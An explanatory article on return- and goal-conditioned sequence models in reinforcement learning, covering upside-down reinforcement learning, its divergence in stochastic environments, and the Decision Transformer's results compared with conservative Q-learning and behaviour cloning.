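# Return- and goal-conditioned sequence models: giving a fixed model its objective as an input

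## An objective given as an input to a trained model

A return- or goal-conditioned sequence model is a trained model that chooses actions based on an objective included in its input. The objective can be a score or place to reach, or a sentence describing a task. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same whichever objective the user supplies. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions to obtain reward, but robots that follow written instructions and language-model agents with a goal in their prompt work in a similar way. One trained model could then serve many purposes, provided that what it learned about the world under one objective is useful for another. Separability is the degree to which a fixed model can take a new objective and pursue it competently.

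### States, actions and rewards

A commuter travels from home to an office each morning and keeps a diary of her trips. The *state* is her current situation, including where she is and what time it is. The *action* is what she does next. At home she takes the bus or the bicycle, and at the corner near the office she stops for coffee or goes straight on. She gives herself one point for a coffee and two for being at her desk by nine. These points are *rewards*, and the rule that assigns them is the reward function. A morning from front door to desk is an *episode*, and its record of states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, here from zero to three. The *return-to-go* is the part of that sum still to come at a given step, such as when she is at the corner.

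A *policy* is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The commuter takes the bus on four mornings out of five, so her policy gives that action a probability of 0.8. Her environment is *stochastic* because the same bus from the same stop does not always get her in on time.

Suppose an engineer has the diary but cannot send her on more trips. Learning from a fixed dataset like this is *offline* reinforcement learning. The policy that produced the data is the *behaviour policy*, and it may be a mixture if several people kept the diary. If nobody in the dataset ever walked to work, it contains no direct evidence of how long walking takes.

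### Three places for an objective

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the objective is the reward used during training. An algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the policy's expected return, and the reward function is no longer used once training stops. The finished policy takes only the state as input. A reward for coffee and punctuality, for example, affects its choices only through the trained weights, which make some actions more likely than others. An engineer who wanted the cheapest journey instead would have to train again. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* that conventional offline methods tie an agent to one task in this way.

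A planner keeps its objective separate from its *world model*, the part of the system that predicts how the environment responds to actions. It runs candidate actions through the world model, scores the predicted results against the objective and carries out the best candidate. Sobal and colleagues built a planner for simulated navigation and made it avoid a place instead of reaching it by reversing the sign of the cost, without retraining anything. However, on good-quality data in a two-room layout, their planner reached its goal in 80% of trials, while five learned policies succeeded in between 86% and 100%. The pure case of a planner is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe how it treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, updates the weights by Bayes'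 rule as observations arrive, and plans with the resulting mixture as its world model. No computer can run AIXI exactly. Its objective is also not fully separate from its world model, since it receives its reward from outside and has to learn the reward function along with the rest of the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, generalise the agent so that other utility functions can replace the sum of rewards, partly because AI alignment may call for an objective that a user can specify.

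A fixed policy can also take its objective as an input. The *conditioning input* is the part of the input that specifies the objective. The policy is then $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, the probability of action $a$ given state $s$ and objective $z$. The network maps state and objective directly to action probabilities, so it does not need to search through candidate actions.

Training such a policy requires examples of actions that suit an objective, and *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) describes a common way of getting them from data collected for other purposes. The method labels each recorded trajectory with the outcome it led to, then trains the network to predict the recorded action from the state and that outcome. If the commuter once fell asleep on the bus to the office and ended up at the library, the trip is still a good example of how to get to the library. After training, the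 user enters a desired outcome in place of the achieved one. When the outcome is a return, the method is called *return-conditioned supervised learning*, and the number the user enters is the *target return*. When the outcome is a state to reach, the trained model is a *goal-conditioned policy*. The two founding systems are upside-down reinforcement learning, which trains a "behaviour function" on commands, and the Decision Transformer, which treats returns, states and actions as one sequence to predict.

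A planner has separate, identifiable parts for its world knowledge and its objective. In a conditioned policy, the same weights process both, so experiments are needed to determine how separable they are. Part of the answer, though, follows from the training method alone.

### The reweighting formula

With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit them, training on outcomes has a known end point. Write $\beta(a \mid s)$ for the behaviour policy. The probability that action $a$ and outcome $z$ both follow state $s$ in the data factors in two ways:

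$$P(a, z \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,P(z \mid s, a) = P(z \mid s)\,P(a \mid s, z)$$

The last factor is what the network learns to predict, namely the recorded action given the state and the outcome. Dividing by $P(z \mid s)$ gives the conditioned policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s, z) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(z \mid s, a)}{P(z \mid s)}$$

This is Bayes' rule. It multiplies the behaviour policy's probability for each action by the ratio of how often the outcome followed that action in that state to how often it followed the state overall. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the rule for returns, and *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) uses it for outcomes that are either success or failure. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) factors the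 same kind of joint probability, with the next observation in place of the final outcome, to show how closely policies and world models are related.

Suppose the diary shows that when the commuter was at home at a quarter past eight, she took the bus on 80% of mornings and the bicycle on 20%. She was on time after 50% of the bus trips and 90% of the bicycle trips. She stopped for coffee only when she was already late, so every on-time trip had a return of exactly two. Overall, she was on time with probability $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58$. For a target return of two, the bus has probability $0.8 \times 0.5 / 0.58 \approx 0.69$ and the bicycle $0.2 \times 0.9 / 0.58 \approx 0.31$.

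| | Bus | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Chance of being on time after this action | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Policy conditioned on being on time | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Policy conditioned on being late | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Conditioning on punctuality therefore shifts the policy towards the bicycle, which is the better choice, but the policy still takes the bus on more than two mornings out of three. Following it would raise the share of punctual mornings from 58% to about 62%, whereas cycling every day would raise it to 90%. The gap remains because the formula reweights past choices and does not search for the best action.

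Russo has a more extreme example, in which two options succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505 and the behaviour policy picks evenly between them. Conditioning on success raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the available gain. He also proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. In a one-decision problem, the relative gain equals the variance of the actions' success probabilities divided by the square of their mean, both weighted by the behaviour policy. For the commuter, the relative gain is 7.6%. Conditioning therefore helps most when the data mix good and bad choices, and very little when everyone already acted alike.

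The behaviour policy also enters the formula less visibly, through the term $P(z \mid s, a)$, which depends both on how the world responds to the action and on what the commuter usually did afterwards. If she had dawdled at a newsagent every time she cycled, the diary would contain many late arrivals by bicycle, and a policy conditioned on punctuality would avoid cycling even though the ride itself was as fast as ever. What a conditioned policy learns about the world from such data is therefore mixed with the habits of whoever produced the data.

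Now suppose the user asks for a return of three, meaning a coffee and a punctual arrival. No morning in the diary has that return, so $P(z \mid s)$ is zero, as is $P(z \mid s, a)$ for both actions, and the formula gives $0/0$, which is undefined. Russo rules this case out by assuming that success has a nonzero chance from every state. Brandfonbrener and colleagues require the requested return to occur in the data with at least some minimum frequency. This is a condition on *coverage*, which is how often the training data contain the requested return or pairing of state and goal. Coverage matters even when it is above zero, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues' upper bound on the return lost through imperfect training is inversely proportional to that minimum frequency.

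A network accepts a return of three like any other number and outputs action probabilities, which it extrapolates from the function it learned while fitting returns of zero, one and two. The extrapolation may turn out well. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that a small and suitably structured class of policies can use low-return trajectories to inform its predictions for high returns, and Emmons and colleagues argue that a policy needs enough regularisation (constraints that keep a network from fitting its data too closely) to generalise to new goals. But the formula doesn't define a correct output for a return of three, so the engineer has to run the policy to see how well it works.

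### What to ask of such a system

Three questions help assess how separable a system is. Does changing the conditioning input change the system's behaviour? Does the behaviour still change, and as the user intended, when the objective was absent from training? Is knowledge learned under some objectives enough to pursue others?

A model can change its behaviour when its objective changes and still have very little separability. For example, a model that had memorised one routine for each of ten goals would switch between them perfectly but have no routine for an eleventh. The most demanding question is whether knowledge is shared across objectives, so that the facts about buses and roads that helped to predict punctual mornings are also available when the user wants a cheap one.

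An objective can be absent from training in several ways, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. The user may ask for a new level of a known reward, such as a return of three when the highest return in the training data is two. The user may name a new goal of a known kind, such as the swimming pool when the training goals were the office, the library and the station. Or the user may supply a new reward function, such as one that gives a point for every minute spent in the sun.

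The input format partly determines which objectives a user can specify. A return-conditioned policy takes a number on one fixed scale, so the user cannot enter a new reward function. A goal-conditioned policy whose goal is a location accepts any location in its input format, but the user cannot also specify that it take the cheapest route. Instructions in words can express almost any objective, but this does not guarantee that the model can achieve it.

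Some policies take a reward function as their input. Researchers call them behaviour foundation models and train them on trajectories without rewards. Training gives each state a list of features $\varphi(s)$, and a vector $z$ of weights on those features defines a reward, $\varphi(s)^{\top} z$. The policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ learns to score highly on the rewards defined by many such vectors. At test time the user labels some states with a new reward, linear regression finds the vector that best reproduces the labels, and the policy takes that vector as input. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Touati and colleagues reached about 80% of the performance of leading methods trained to convergence on each task.

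That is good evidence that a model can use knowledge it acquired without a given reward function to pursue that reward. But the features must be able to express the new reward, at least approximately, as a weighted sum, and someone must supply the reward labels. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that labels can't be supplied in advance when the reward is a user's live reaction, so the paper has the model explore to discover the reward.

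A model that adapts to new reward functions may still fail when the environment varies. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested changes in reward and environment separately in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, using a grid of 81 squares, each with its own reward. Over six attempts, behaviour foundation models adapted to reward functions they had never trained on, as long as the grid's layout stayed fixed. When training covered several shuffled layouts, their performance collapsed. The policy could not tell which layout it was in, so it learned a kind of average over all of them. Adding a component that estimates the current layout from recent moves restored adaptation.

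## Upside-down reinforcement learning: following commands for reward

Upside-down reinforcement learning conditions the model on a *command* made up of a target return and a *horizon*, the number of steps in which to collect that return. Schmidhuber (2019) proposed the method in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, and Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) built the first concrete version in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*.

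### The behaviour function

The name refers to a swap of inputs and outputs. Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn an action-value function $Q(s, a)$, which predicts the return that will follow action $a$ in state $s$. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted return. Upside-down reinforcement learning instead trains a *behaviour function* $B(s, d^r, d^h)$, which takes the state, the desired return $d^r$ and the desired horizon $d^h$ as inputs and outputs a probability for each action.

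Srivastava and colleagues illustrate this with a four-state environment. In state $s_0$, action $a_1$ leads to $s_1$ with a reward of 2, and action $a_2$ leads to $s_2$ with a reward of 1. In $s_1$ the only action is $a_3$, which leads to $s_3$ with a reward of −1. Episodes start in $s_0$ or $s_1$ and end in $s_2$ or $s_3$.

To build the behaviour function, we take every *segment*, or run of consecutive steps, from each recorded trajectory. For each segment, we record its starting state, total reward, length and first action. The trajectory from $s_0$ through $s_1$ to $s_3$ has three segments, and the trajectory from $s_0$ to $s_2$ has one. Episodes that start in $s_1$ only repeat a segment already recorded.

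| Segment | State | Desired return | Desired horizon | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0 \to s_1$ | $s_0$ | 2 | 1 | $a_1$ |
| $s_0 \to s_2$ | $s_0$ | 1 | 1 | $a_2$ |
| $s_0 \to s_1 \to s_3$ | $s_0$ | 1 | 2 | $a_1$ |
| $s_1 \to s_3$ | $s_1$ | −1 | 1 | $a_3$ |

Sometimes several actions fit the same command. If the step from $s_0$ to $s_2$ had a reward of 2, both $a_1$ and $a_2$ would earn 2 in one step. With 30 recorded uses of $a_1$ and 10 of $a_2$, the behaviour function would give them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. This is the reweighting formula again, with the return and the horizon together as the outcome.

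The table contains information that an action-value function lacks. Both actions in $s_0$ lead to a total return of 1, so an action-value function for the whole episode rates them equally, whereas the table distinguishes the action that quickly earns 2 from the one that quickly earns 1. But the table doesn't record where an action leads, so a user who wanted to finish in $s_3$ couldn't find out how from the four commands, although the transition is in the data. Srivastava and colleagues similarly contrast a behaviour function, which encodes only what is relevant to following commands, with a world model, which is meant to encode everything about the environment. Schmidhuber's proposal allows richer commands, which can name a state to reach or require the agent to visit a state at least three times but no more than five. However, someone has to choose these commands before training, and in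 practice the network can train on only finitely many.

### Training on the agent's own history

A table has no entry for a return of 3, and most environments have too many states to list. Srivastava and colleagues therefore use a neural network and train it by supervised learning. For a set of trajectories $\mathcal{T}$, the best behaviour function is

$$B^*_{\mathcal{T}} = \arg\min_B \sum_{(t_1, t_2)} L\big(B(s_{t_1}, d^r, d^h),\, a_{t_1}\big)$$

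where the sum runs over all segments, from step $t_1$ to step $t_2$, and $d^r$ and $d^h$ are the return and length of each segment. The loss $L$ is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the recorded action a high probability. These hindsight labels do not depend on the command the agent was following at the time. Schmidhuber points out that a single trial of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million training examples in this way.

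The agent also has to collect its own data, which it does in a loop. The numbers in brackets are the settings for a simulated lunar landing.

1. The agent plays some episodes with random actions (50) and stores them in a *replay buffer*. The buffer has a maximum size (600 episodes) and keeps the episodes with the highest returns so far.
2. The algorithm samples segments from the buffer and trains the network to predict their first actions. Srivastava and colleagues used only segments that run to the end of an episode, so the desired return in training is always the return-to-go.
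3. The algorithm takes the best episodes in the buffer (100) and computes the mean $M$ and standard deviation $S$ of their returns. It sets the desired horizon to their average length and draws desired returns uniformly from the range between $M$ and $M + S$.
4. The agent plays new episodes under these commands (20) and adds them to the buffer. The loop then goes back to step 2.

For example, if the best episodes had a mean return of 120 and a standard deviation of 30, the new commands would specify returns between 120 and 150. The training loss does not favour high returns over low ones. The pressure towards higher returns comes from the choice of commands and from the buffer, both outside the network. In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) call the part that carries out commands the worker and the part that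 issues them the manager.

After each step of an episode, the algorithm updates the command by subtracting the reward just received from the desired return and one from the horizon. Suppose the command in $s_0$ is a return of 1 in two steps. The table gives $a_1$, which earns 2 and leads to $s_1$. The command is then a return of −1 in one step, for which the table gives $a_3$.

Reward-conditioned policies, a closely related method that Kumar and colleagues introduced the same year, show why the update matters. Srivastava and colleagues criticise one version of the method for training on the return-to-go but holding the target return fixed while the policy acts. In an environment that gives one point per step, states late in an episode appear in the training data only with low returns-to-go, so a fixed high target pairs them with a value they never had in training. Goal-conditioned supervised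 learning, which Ghosh and colleagues also introduced in 2019, labels data in hindsight too, but it uses a state to reach instead of a return and keeps the horizon fixed.

### Experiments

Srivastava and colleagues compared their agents with two standard algorithms, the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns action values, and advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains a policy using a value function. They tuned each algorithm separately, then trained it 20 times for 10 million steps each, with different random seeds.

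In the lunar landing task, the agent sees eight numbers that describe the spacecraft and fires one of its engines or none. A return of 100 to 140 means a successful landing, and close-to-optimal policies score above 200. The upside-down agents learned to land consistently, but some levelled off at lower returns, and on average they did worse than DQN and A2C. In the video game TakeCover, the agent dodges fireballs and gets a point for every step it survives. The game counts as solved at an average of 750 points, and the time limit caps the score at 2,100. The upside-down agents comfortably outperformed DQN and A2C in this game.

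Srivastava and colleagues then changed the lunar landing task so that the agent received all of its reward at the last step, though the same actions still led to the same total return. The upside-down agents now learned faster and more reliably than DQN and A2C, which both struggled. A2C could still reach high returns with the right settings, but its training was unstable. Q-learning relies on *dynamic programming*, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it, so a reward at the end affects the values of early states only through many intermediate estimates. The behaviour function avoids this problem because every step's label already contains the final return.

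The team also compared the upside-down agent with three policy-learning algorithms, TRPO, PPO and DDPG, on two tasks with continuous actions, controlling a swimming robot and balancing a double pendulum on a cart. When they delayed the swimmer's rewards, the agent kept much of its performance with the same settings, so handling delayed rewards is a strength of the method. The lunar landing results also show how much a ranking of algorithms can depend on the reward function. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers often develop reward functions alongside existing algorithms and may unintentionally favour those algorithms.

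### Commanding a different return after training

An agent can score highly without following its commands. A network can reduce its training loss even if its output barely depends on the command, especially early in training, when the recorded episodes are all alike. To counter this, Srivastava and colleagues used the command to rescale what the network computes from the observation. In one design, the network turns the command into numbers between zero and one and multiplies the observation's features by them.

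After training, agents received a range of desired returns, and the returns they obtained were averaged over 100 episodes for each. For randomly selected agents in both versions of the lunar landing task, the obtained return correlated strongly with the desired return. Changing the input therefore changed the behaviour, mostly in the intended direction. This result is more impressive because later training used only episodes with near-maximum returns. The low returns were not new objectives, though, since the agents had produced poor episodes earlier in training.

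Another agent, trained on the delayed-reward version with a different random seed, scored above 200 for most desired returns and did worse only when the desired return was very low. Measuring only the highest score would not have revealed the difference between these agents. In TakeCover, the commands had a weaker effect. Returns below 200 were impossible, and raising the desired return increased the spread of the actual returns more than their average.

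Choosing which episodes to keep in the replay buffer involves a trade-off between high returns and control over the return. Schmidhuber notes that discarding less rewarding trials saves computation and steers the agent towards its recent successes, but risks making it forget how to follow commands for low rewards. Suppose a game developer wants an opponent that plays at a beginner's level. The agent produced many episodes at that level early in training, but the buffer has since replaced them with better ones, so the network may no longer reliably follow a command for a low return. The objectives a user can choose therefore depend on which episodes the algorithm kept. Schmidhuber also describes the extreme case of training a smaller network, with no command input, to imitate the successful episodes. That network may be enough for one task, but users cannot change its objective.

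Ashley and colleagues provide further evidence on the buffer's influence. They trained agents on relative commands, an idea from Schmidhuber's proposal, by adding an input that specifies whether the return should be less than, equal to or more than a given number. They made the training examples by pairing recorded episodes at random and comparing their returns.

In one test by Ashley and colleagues, the agent chose between six levers, each paying its own number, from 1 to 6. When commanded to get a return of less than 5, the trained policy mostly chose lever 4, although levers 1 to 3 were also correct. When commanded to get more than a given number, it mostly chose lever 6. Ashley and colleagues suspect the small buffer was the cause, because it held only 100 episodes and filled up with high returns as the commands became more demanding. In their other test, balancing a pole on a cart, the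 buffer had no size limit. There, commands for more than a given return produced only slightly more, while commands for less produced far less. The agents followed the commands in both tests, but which of the permitted returns they produced seems to have depended on the mix of training examples. This explanation remains a hypothesis, since the two tests differed in more than their buffers.

### Repeated training in a stochastic environment

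The algorithm trains on data from its own earlier policies, but in stochastic environments each round is not guaranteed to improve on the last. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*. They assumed unlimited data, finitely many states and a perfect fit, so the failure does not come from a weak network or too little experience. Their commands specify a state to reach, but the state can include a running total of rewards, so commands can also specify returns.

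The counterexample has two states, 0 and 1. Each episode starts in state 0 and lasts one step. Action 0 leads to state 0 with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to state 1. Action 1 leads to state 1 with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to state 0. The goal is state 0 in half of the commands and state 1 in the other half. When $\alpha$ is above one half, the best policy always takes the action with the same number as the goal and succeeds with probability $\alpha$.

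Let $\alpha$ be 0.6, and suppose the agent already has the best policy. Since the two goals are equally common, it takes each action in half of the episodes. An episode contains action 1 and ends in state 1 with probability $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. It contains action 0 and ends in state 1 with probability $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. The hindsight labels turn all of these episodes into examples of reaching state 1, including those where the agent was aiming for state 0 and missed. When the command names state 1, the retrained policy therefore takes action 1 with probability $0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6$, whereas the old policy always took it. Its success rate is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$, down from 0.6.

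Another round of training changes nothing, because the agent still takes each action half of the time. An agent that starts with random choices improves from 0.5 to 0.52 and then also stops there. "Diverge" in the title means that the policy settles away from the optimum and that a round of training can make it worse.

Russo's proof that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate still holds, because it compares the conditioned policy with the behaviour policy. Here the data combine episodes for both goals, and without the original commands they look as if they came from a policy that chooses at random and succeeds half the time. Conditioning improves on that policy, but relabelling has discarded the information about which goal the agent was pursuing.

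Štrupl and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs in a wide class of environments. It occurs whenever, with one step left, two goals have no best action in common and every action has some chance of reaching either goal. In the two-state example, the success rate after training is $\alpha^2 + (1 - \alpha)^2$, which gives the following values.

| $\alpha$ | Best possible success rate | Success rate after training | Shortfall |
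|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.520 | 0.080 |
| 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.820 | 0.080 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.010 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Schmidhuber intended the simple version of the algorithm only for deterministic environments. For stochastic ones, he proposed commands for expected rewards, so that a few lucky episodes would not mislead the agent. But when the next state is also random, estimating those expectations takes dynamic programming, which reintroduces much of what the method was meant to avoid. Researchers have used the simple version in stochastic environments anyway, partly because many of these environments are only slightly random.

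Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) give this practice some theoretical support in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that the trained agent behaves almost optimally if the environment's transition probabilities are close enough to those of a deterministic environment. The success rate is continuous at deterministic environments, so a small enough amount of randomness changes it only slightly, as in the bottom rows of the table. From the second round of training onwards, the policies can be discontinuous there in the ordinary sense, but they are continuous in a special sense that the paper defines. The paper also gives the first explicit estimates of how much policies and values can change as the transition probabilities change.

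The continuity results hold after any finite number of training rounds. In the limit of infinite training, the paper proves them for two special cases, one of which is a deterministic environment with a single optimal policy. It also proves them without such restrictions for a modified algorithm that mixes some uniformly random choice into the policy after each round. The guarantee can fail at stochastic environments, and the paper gives an example where the success rate appears to jump at one. The proofs also assume finitely many states and unlimited data, so they do not cover a neural network's errors in generalising to new commands.

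## Decision Transformer: asking a sequence model for a score

The Decision Transformer is a network that is built like a language model and predicts actions from a requested return and the recent past. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for offline reinforcement learning, so it never collects episodes of its own. The user enters a target return, as in upside-down reinforcement learning, but no horizon.

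### A trajectory as a sequence

Chen and colleagues represent a trajectory as a sequence that lists, for each step $t$, the return-to-go $\hat{R}_t$, the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$, in that order. Suppose the commuter takes the bus, reaches the corner late, stops for coffee and then walks to her desk. Her only reward is one point for the coffee, so the sequence is 1, home, bus; 1, corner, coffee; 0, café, walk. The sequence contains returns-to-go instead of rewards because the next action should depend on the reward still wanted, not the reward already received.

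Each element of the sequence becomes a *token*, the unit that a transformer processes. Separate linear layers turn returns, states and actions into vectors of equal length, and the network adds a learned vector for the time step. If the state is an image, a convolutional network processes it first. The network receives only the last $K$ steps, which make up $3K$ tokens. Chen and colleagues set $K$ to 20 for most simulated robots and to 30 or 50 for Atari video games.

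A transformer combines information from different tokens through *attention*. In each attention layer, the output for token $i$ is a weighted average:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

Here $v_j$ is a vector computed from token $j$, and the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ depends on how well tokens $i$ and $j$ match. The sum stops at $i$, which makes the transformer *causal*, meaning the output at a state token can't depend on later tokens, including the action to be predicted.

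During training, the network predicts each action $a_t$ from its output at the state token $s_t$. The loss is cross-entropy for discrete actions and squared error for continuous ones. Because the loss covers only actions, the network learns how the environment works only as far as this helps it predict recorded actions. Chen and colleagues found that also predicting states or returns did not improve performance. The Trajectory Transformer, which Janner and colleagues introduced the same year, also predicts states and returns, which brings it closer to a world model.

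To use the trained network, the user enters a target return and the starting state. For the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Chen and colleagues entered 3,600. If the first action earns a reward of 3, the program subtracts 3 from the target, so the next return-to-go is 3,597. The network receives this number with the new state and the preceding tokens, then outputs another action. This repeats until the episode ends. The reweighting formula still describes the training target, except that it now includes the recent history as well as the state.

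### Shortest paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a directed graph of 20 nodes. The agent moves along the edges and receives −1 at every node except the goal, where it receives 0. The return is therefore minus the path's length, so the shortest path has the highest return. The training data are 1,000 random walks of ten steps each, with no expert examples.

Suppose one walk takes five steps from node A to the goal and another takes two. The training labels at A are −5 for the first walk and −2 for the second, so requesting −2 should produce the first action of the shorter walk. But a user who doesn't know the shortest distance can't know to request −2.

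In this example the network therefore also predicts the return tokens. The program multiplies the predicted probability of each return by the tenth power of a prior, which is proportional to $T + 1 - k$ for a path of length $k$, with $T = 10$. The prior weight is 9 for a two-step path and 6 for a five-step path, so this multiplies the odds of the two-step path over the five-step path by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A length that almost never follows from A in the data remains unlikely, because the network gives it almost no probability before the weighting.

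The generated paths were nearly as short as the best possible ones. About 15.8% of them did not appear as a segment of any training walk, though this does not establish how reliably such models combine partial routes. The rest were already in the data, and the network had to pick them out. Chen and colleagues used the prior only in this example. In their other experiments the user supplies the target, and nothing checks whether it is achievable.

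### The results of 2021

A return-conditioned network can get a high score by *selection*, when the target return makes it imitate the recorded trajectories that scored well. It can also benefit from *transfer*, when training on low-return trajectories improves its actions under a high target. Only transfer suggests that the network shares knowledge across objectives.

The main competing method in 2021 was conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns action values by dynamic programming and keeps them low for actions absent from the data. Chen and colleagues also compared their network with *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to imitate recorded actions without information about their outcomes.

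The Atari experiments used 500,000 steps per game, which is 1% of the experience a DQN agent gathered while learning. The scores below are averages over three training runs, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a professional player. The last two columns give the scores for cloning on the 10% of the data from the highest-scoring episodes and on all of the data.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning, best 10% | Cloning, all data |
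|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 28.5 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 6.6 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 2.5 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The Decision Transformer scored higher than CQL in Breakout, but the gap was smaller than the standard deviation across the three runs, which was 97.5. Both methods played Seaquest very badly. The widest relative gap between the two was in Qbert, where CQL scored almost seven times as high and adding a target return did no better than plain cloning. Dynamic programming could evidently learn to play well from the Qbert data, which the Decision Transformer failed to do.

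D4RL is a collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. Its locomotion tasks use three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. Scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Each robot has a *medium* dataset collected by a mediocre policy, a *medium-replay* dataset of the experience an agent gathered while training to that level, and a *medium-expert* dataset that combines mediocre and expert trajectories. Across these nine datasets, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL averaged 63.9.

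This lead disappeared when Emmons and colleagues ran CQL on a corrected version of the datasets. CQL averaged 80.6 over the same nine datasets, ahead of the Decision Transformer's 74.7. Chen and colleagues had copied CQL's scores from its original paper, and Emmons and colleagues point out that those scores came from an older version of the datasets that had known problems.

The gap was wider on Key-to-Door, a small grid world in which the agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. It gets a reward for reaching the door only if it picked up the key. Trained on 10,000 trajectories of random actions, the Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of episodes and CQL in 13.3%. With 1,000 trajectories, the figures were 71.8% and 13.1%. Return labels have the same advantage over dynamic programming here as in the lunar landing task with delayed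 reward.

However, cloning only the successful episodes worked just as well, with success rates of 95.1% and 69.9%. Random behaviour succeeds 3.1% of the time in this environment, so 10,000 random trajectories contain about 310 successes to imitate, and selecting those successes is enough to explain the result.

Chen and colleagues also tested delayed rewards on the Hopper by moving each trajectory's total reward to its last step. On the medium-replay data, CQL's score fell from 48.6 to 2.0, while the Decision Transformer's fell only from 82.7 to 78.5. Cloning the best trajectories scored 70.6, so here too selecting good examples avoids most of the difficulty.

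Chen and colleagues trained a version of the network to predict returns as well as actions on Key-to-Door. Its estimated probability of success changed during the episode, and its attention concentrated on steps such as picking up the key. This is some evidence that the architecture can learn which events matter for the outcome, as well as which actions to choose. But the ordinary network is trained only to predict actions, so it may not learn the same thing.

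### Requested and achieved returns

After training, Chen and colleagues gave the same network a wide range of target returns and compared the average return it achieved with the return requested. The two were strongly correlated on every task, and in Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker they were almost equal. In Seaquest the network also responded to some targets above the best return in the data, though such targets are unreliable in general.

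This plot is the main evidence that one fixed network implements many policies. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal as a family of policies $\{\pi_z\}$, one for each target $z$.

How smoothly the family covers the range of returns seems to depend on the data. For the robots, Chen and colleagues made the plot with medium-replay datasets, which contain trajectories from many stages of an agent's training and therefore many levels of return. Emmons and colleagues ran a similar test with a simpler network on Walker's medium-expert dataset, where the returns form two clusters, one mediocre and one expert. The network's achieved returns matched only those clusters, and no target produced performance halfway between them. A target of 100 produced a return of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105.

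The near-diagonal lines in the 2021 plot are therefore compatible with selection, because a network that only imitates the matching examples will follow its target closely if the data contain behaviour at every level. The two tests used different networks and different data, so they do not prove that the data caused the difference in results. But a network that had learned how gait determines speed could in principle have produced an intermediate walk, and the network in the second test did not.

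Control over the return can also be poor when the data are varied. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) wanted models whose performance a user can adjust. They trained a Decision Transformer on medium-replay data for the Ant, a four-legged robot. For every target they tried, the robot collected much more reward than requested, leaving the return-to-go far below zero.

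Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to attention. In the first layer, the token for the current state put most of its attention weight on other state tokens and very little on the returns. Since the weights sum to one, more attention to states leaves less for the returns. Their alternative processes returns separately from states and actions, then combines the two in a way that forces the network to use the returns. Compared with the Decision Transformer, it cut the average gap between requested and achieved return by 54.9% on the simulated robots and by 34.4% on Atari.

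The attention weights are indirect evidence, since they come from one layer of one trained model. The improvement from the new design is more persuasive because it shows that the training data supported finer control than the original network achieved. Part of the failure therefore came from how the target was fed into the network.

### Cloning the best share of the data

Chen and colleagues tested the selection explanation with *percentile behaviour cloning*, which ranks the episodes by return, keeps the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the data and trains an ordinary cloning policy on it. If a Decision Transformer merely imitates the best trajectories, this method should do equally well.

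On D4RL's medium and medium-replay datasets, including those for an additional arm-reaching task, cloning the best 10% of the data averaged 56.7, the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1, and cloning all of the data averaged 39.5. Conditioning on a target return therefore helped, but only about as much as discarding the other 90% of the data.

A practical drawback of percentile cloning is that finding the best percentage requires running the resulting policies in the environment. The Decision Transformer also needs outside information, since Chen and colleagues based most of their targets for the robots on expert performance. But unlike with percentile cloning, the user can still request other returns.

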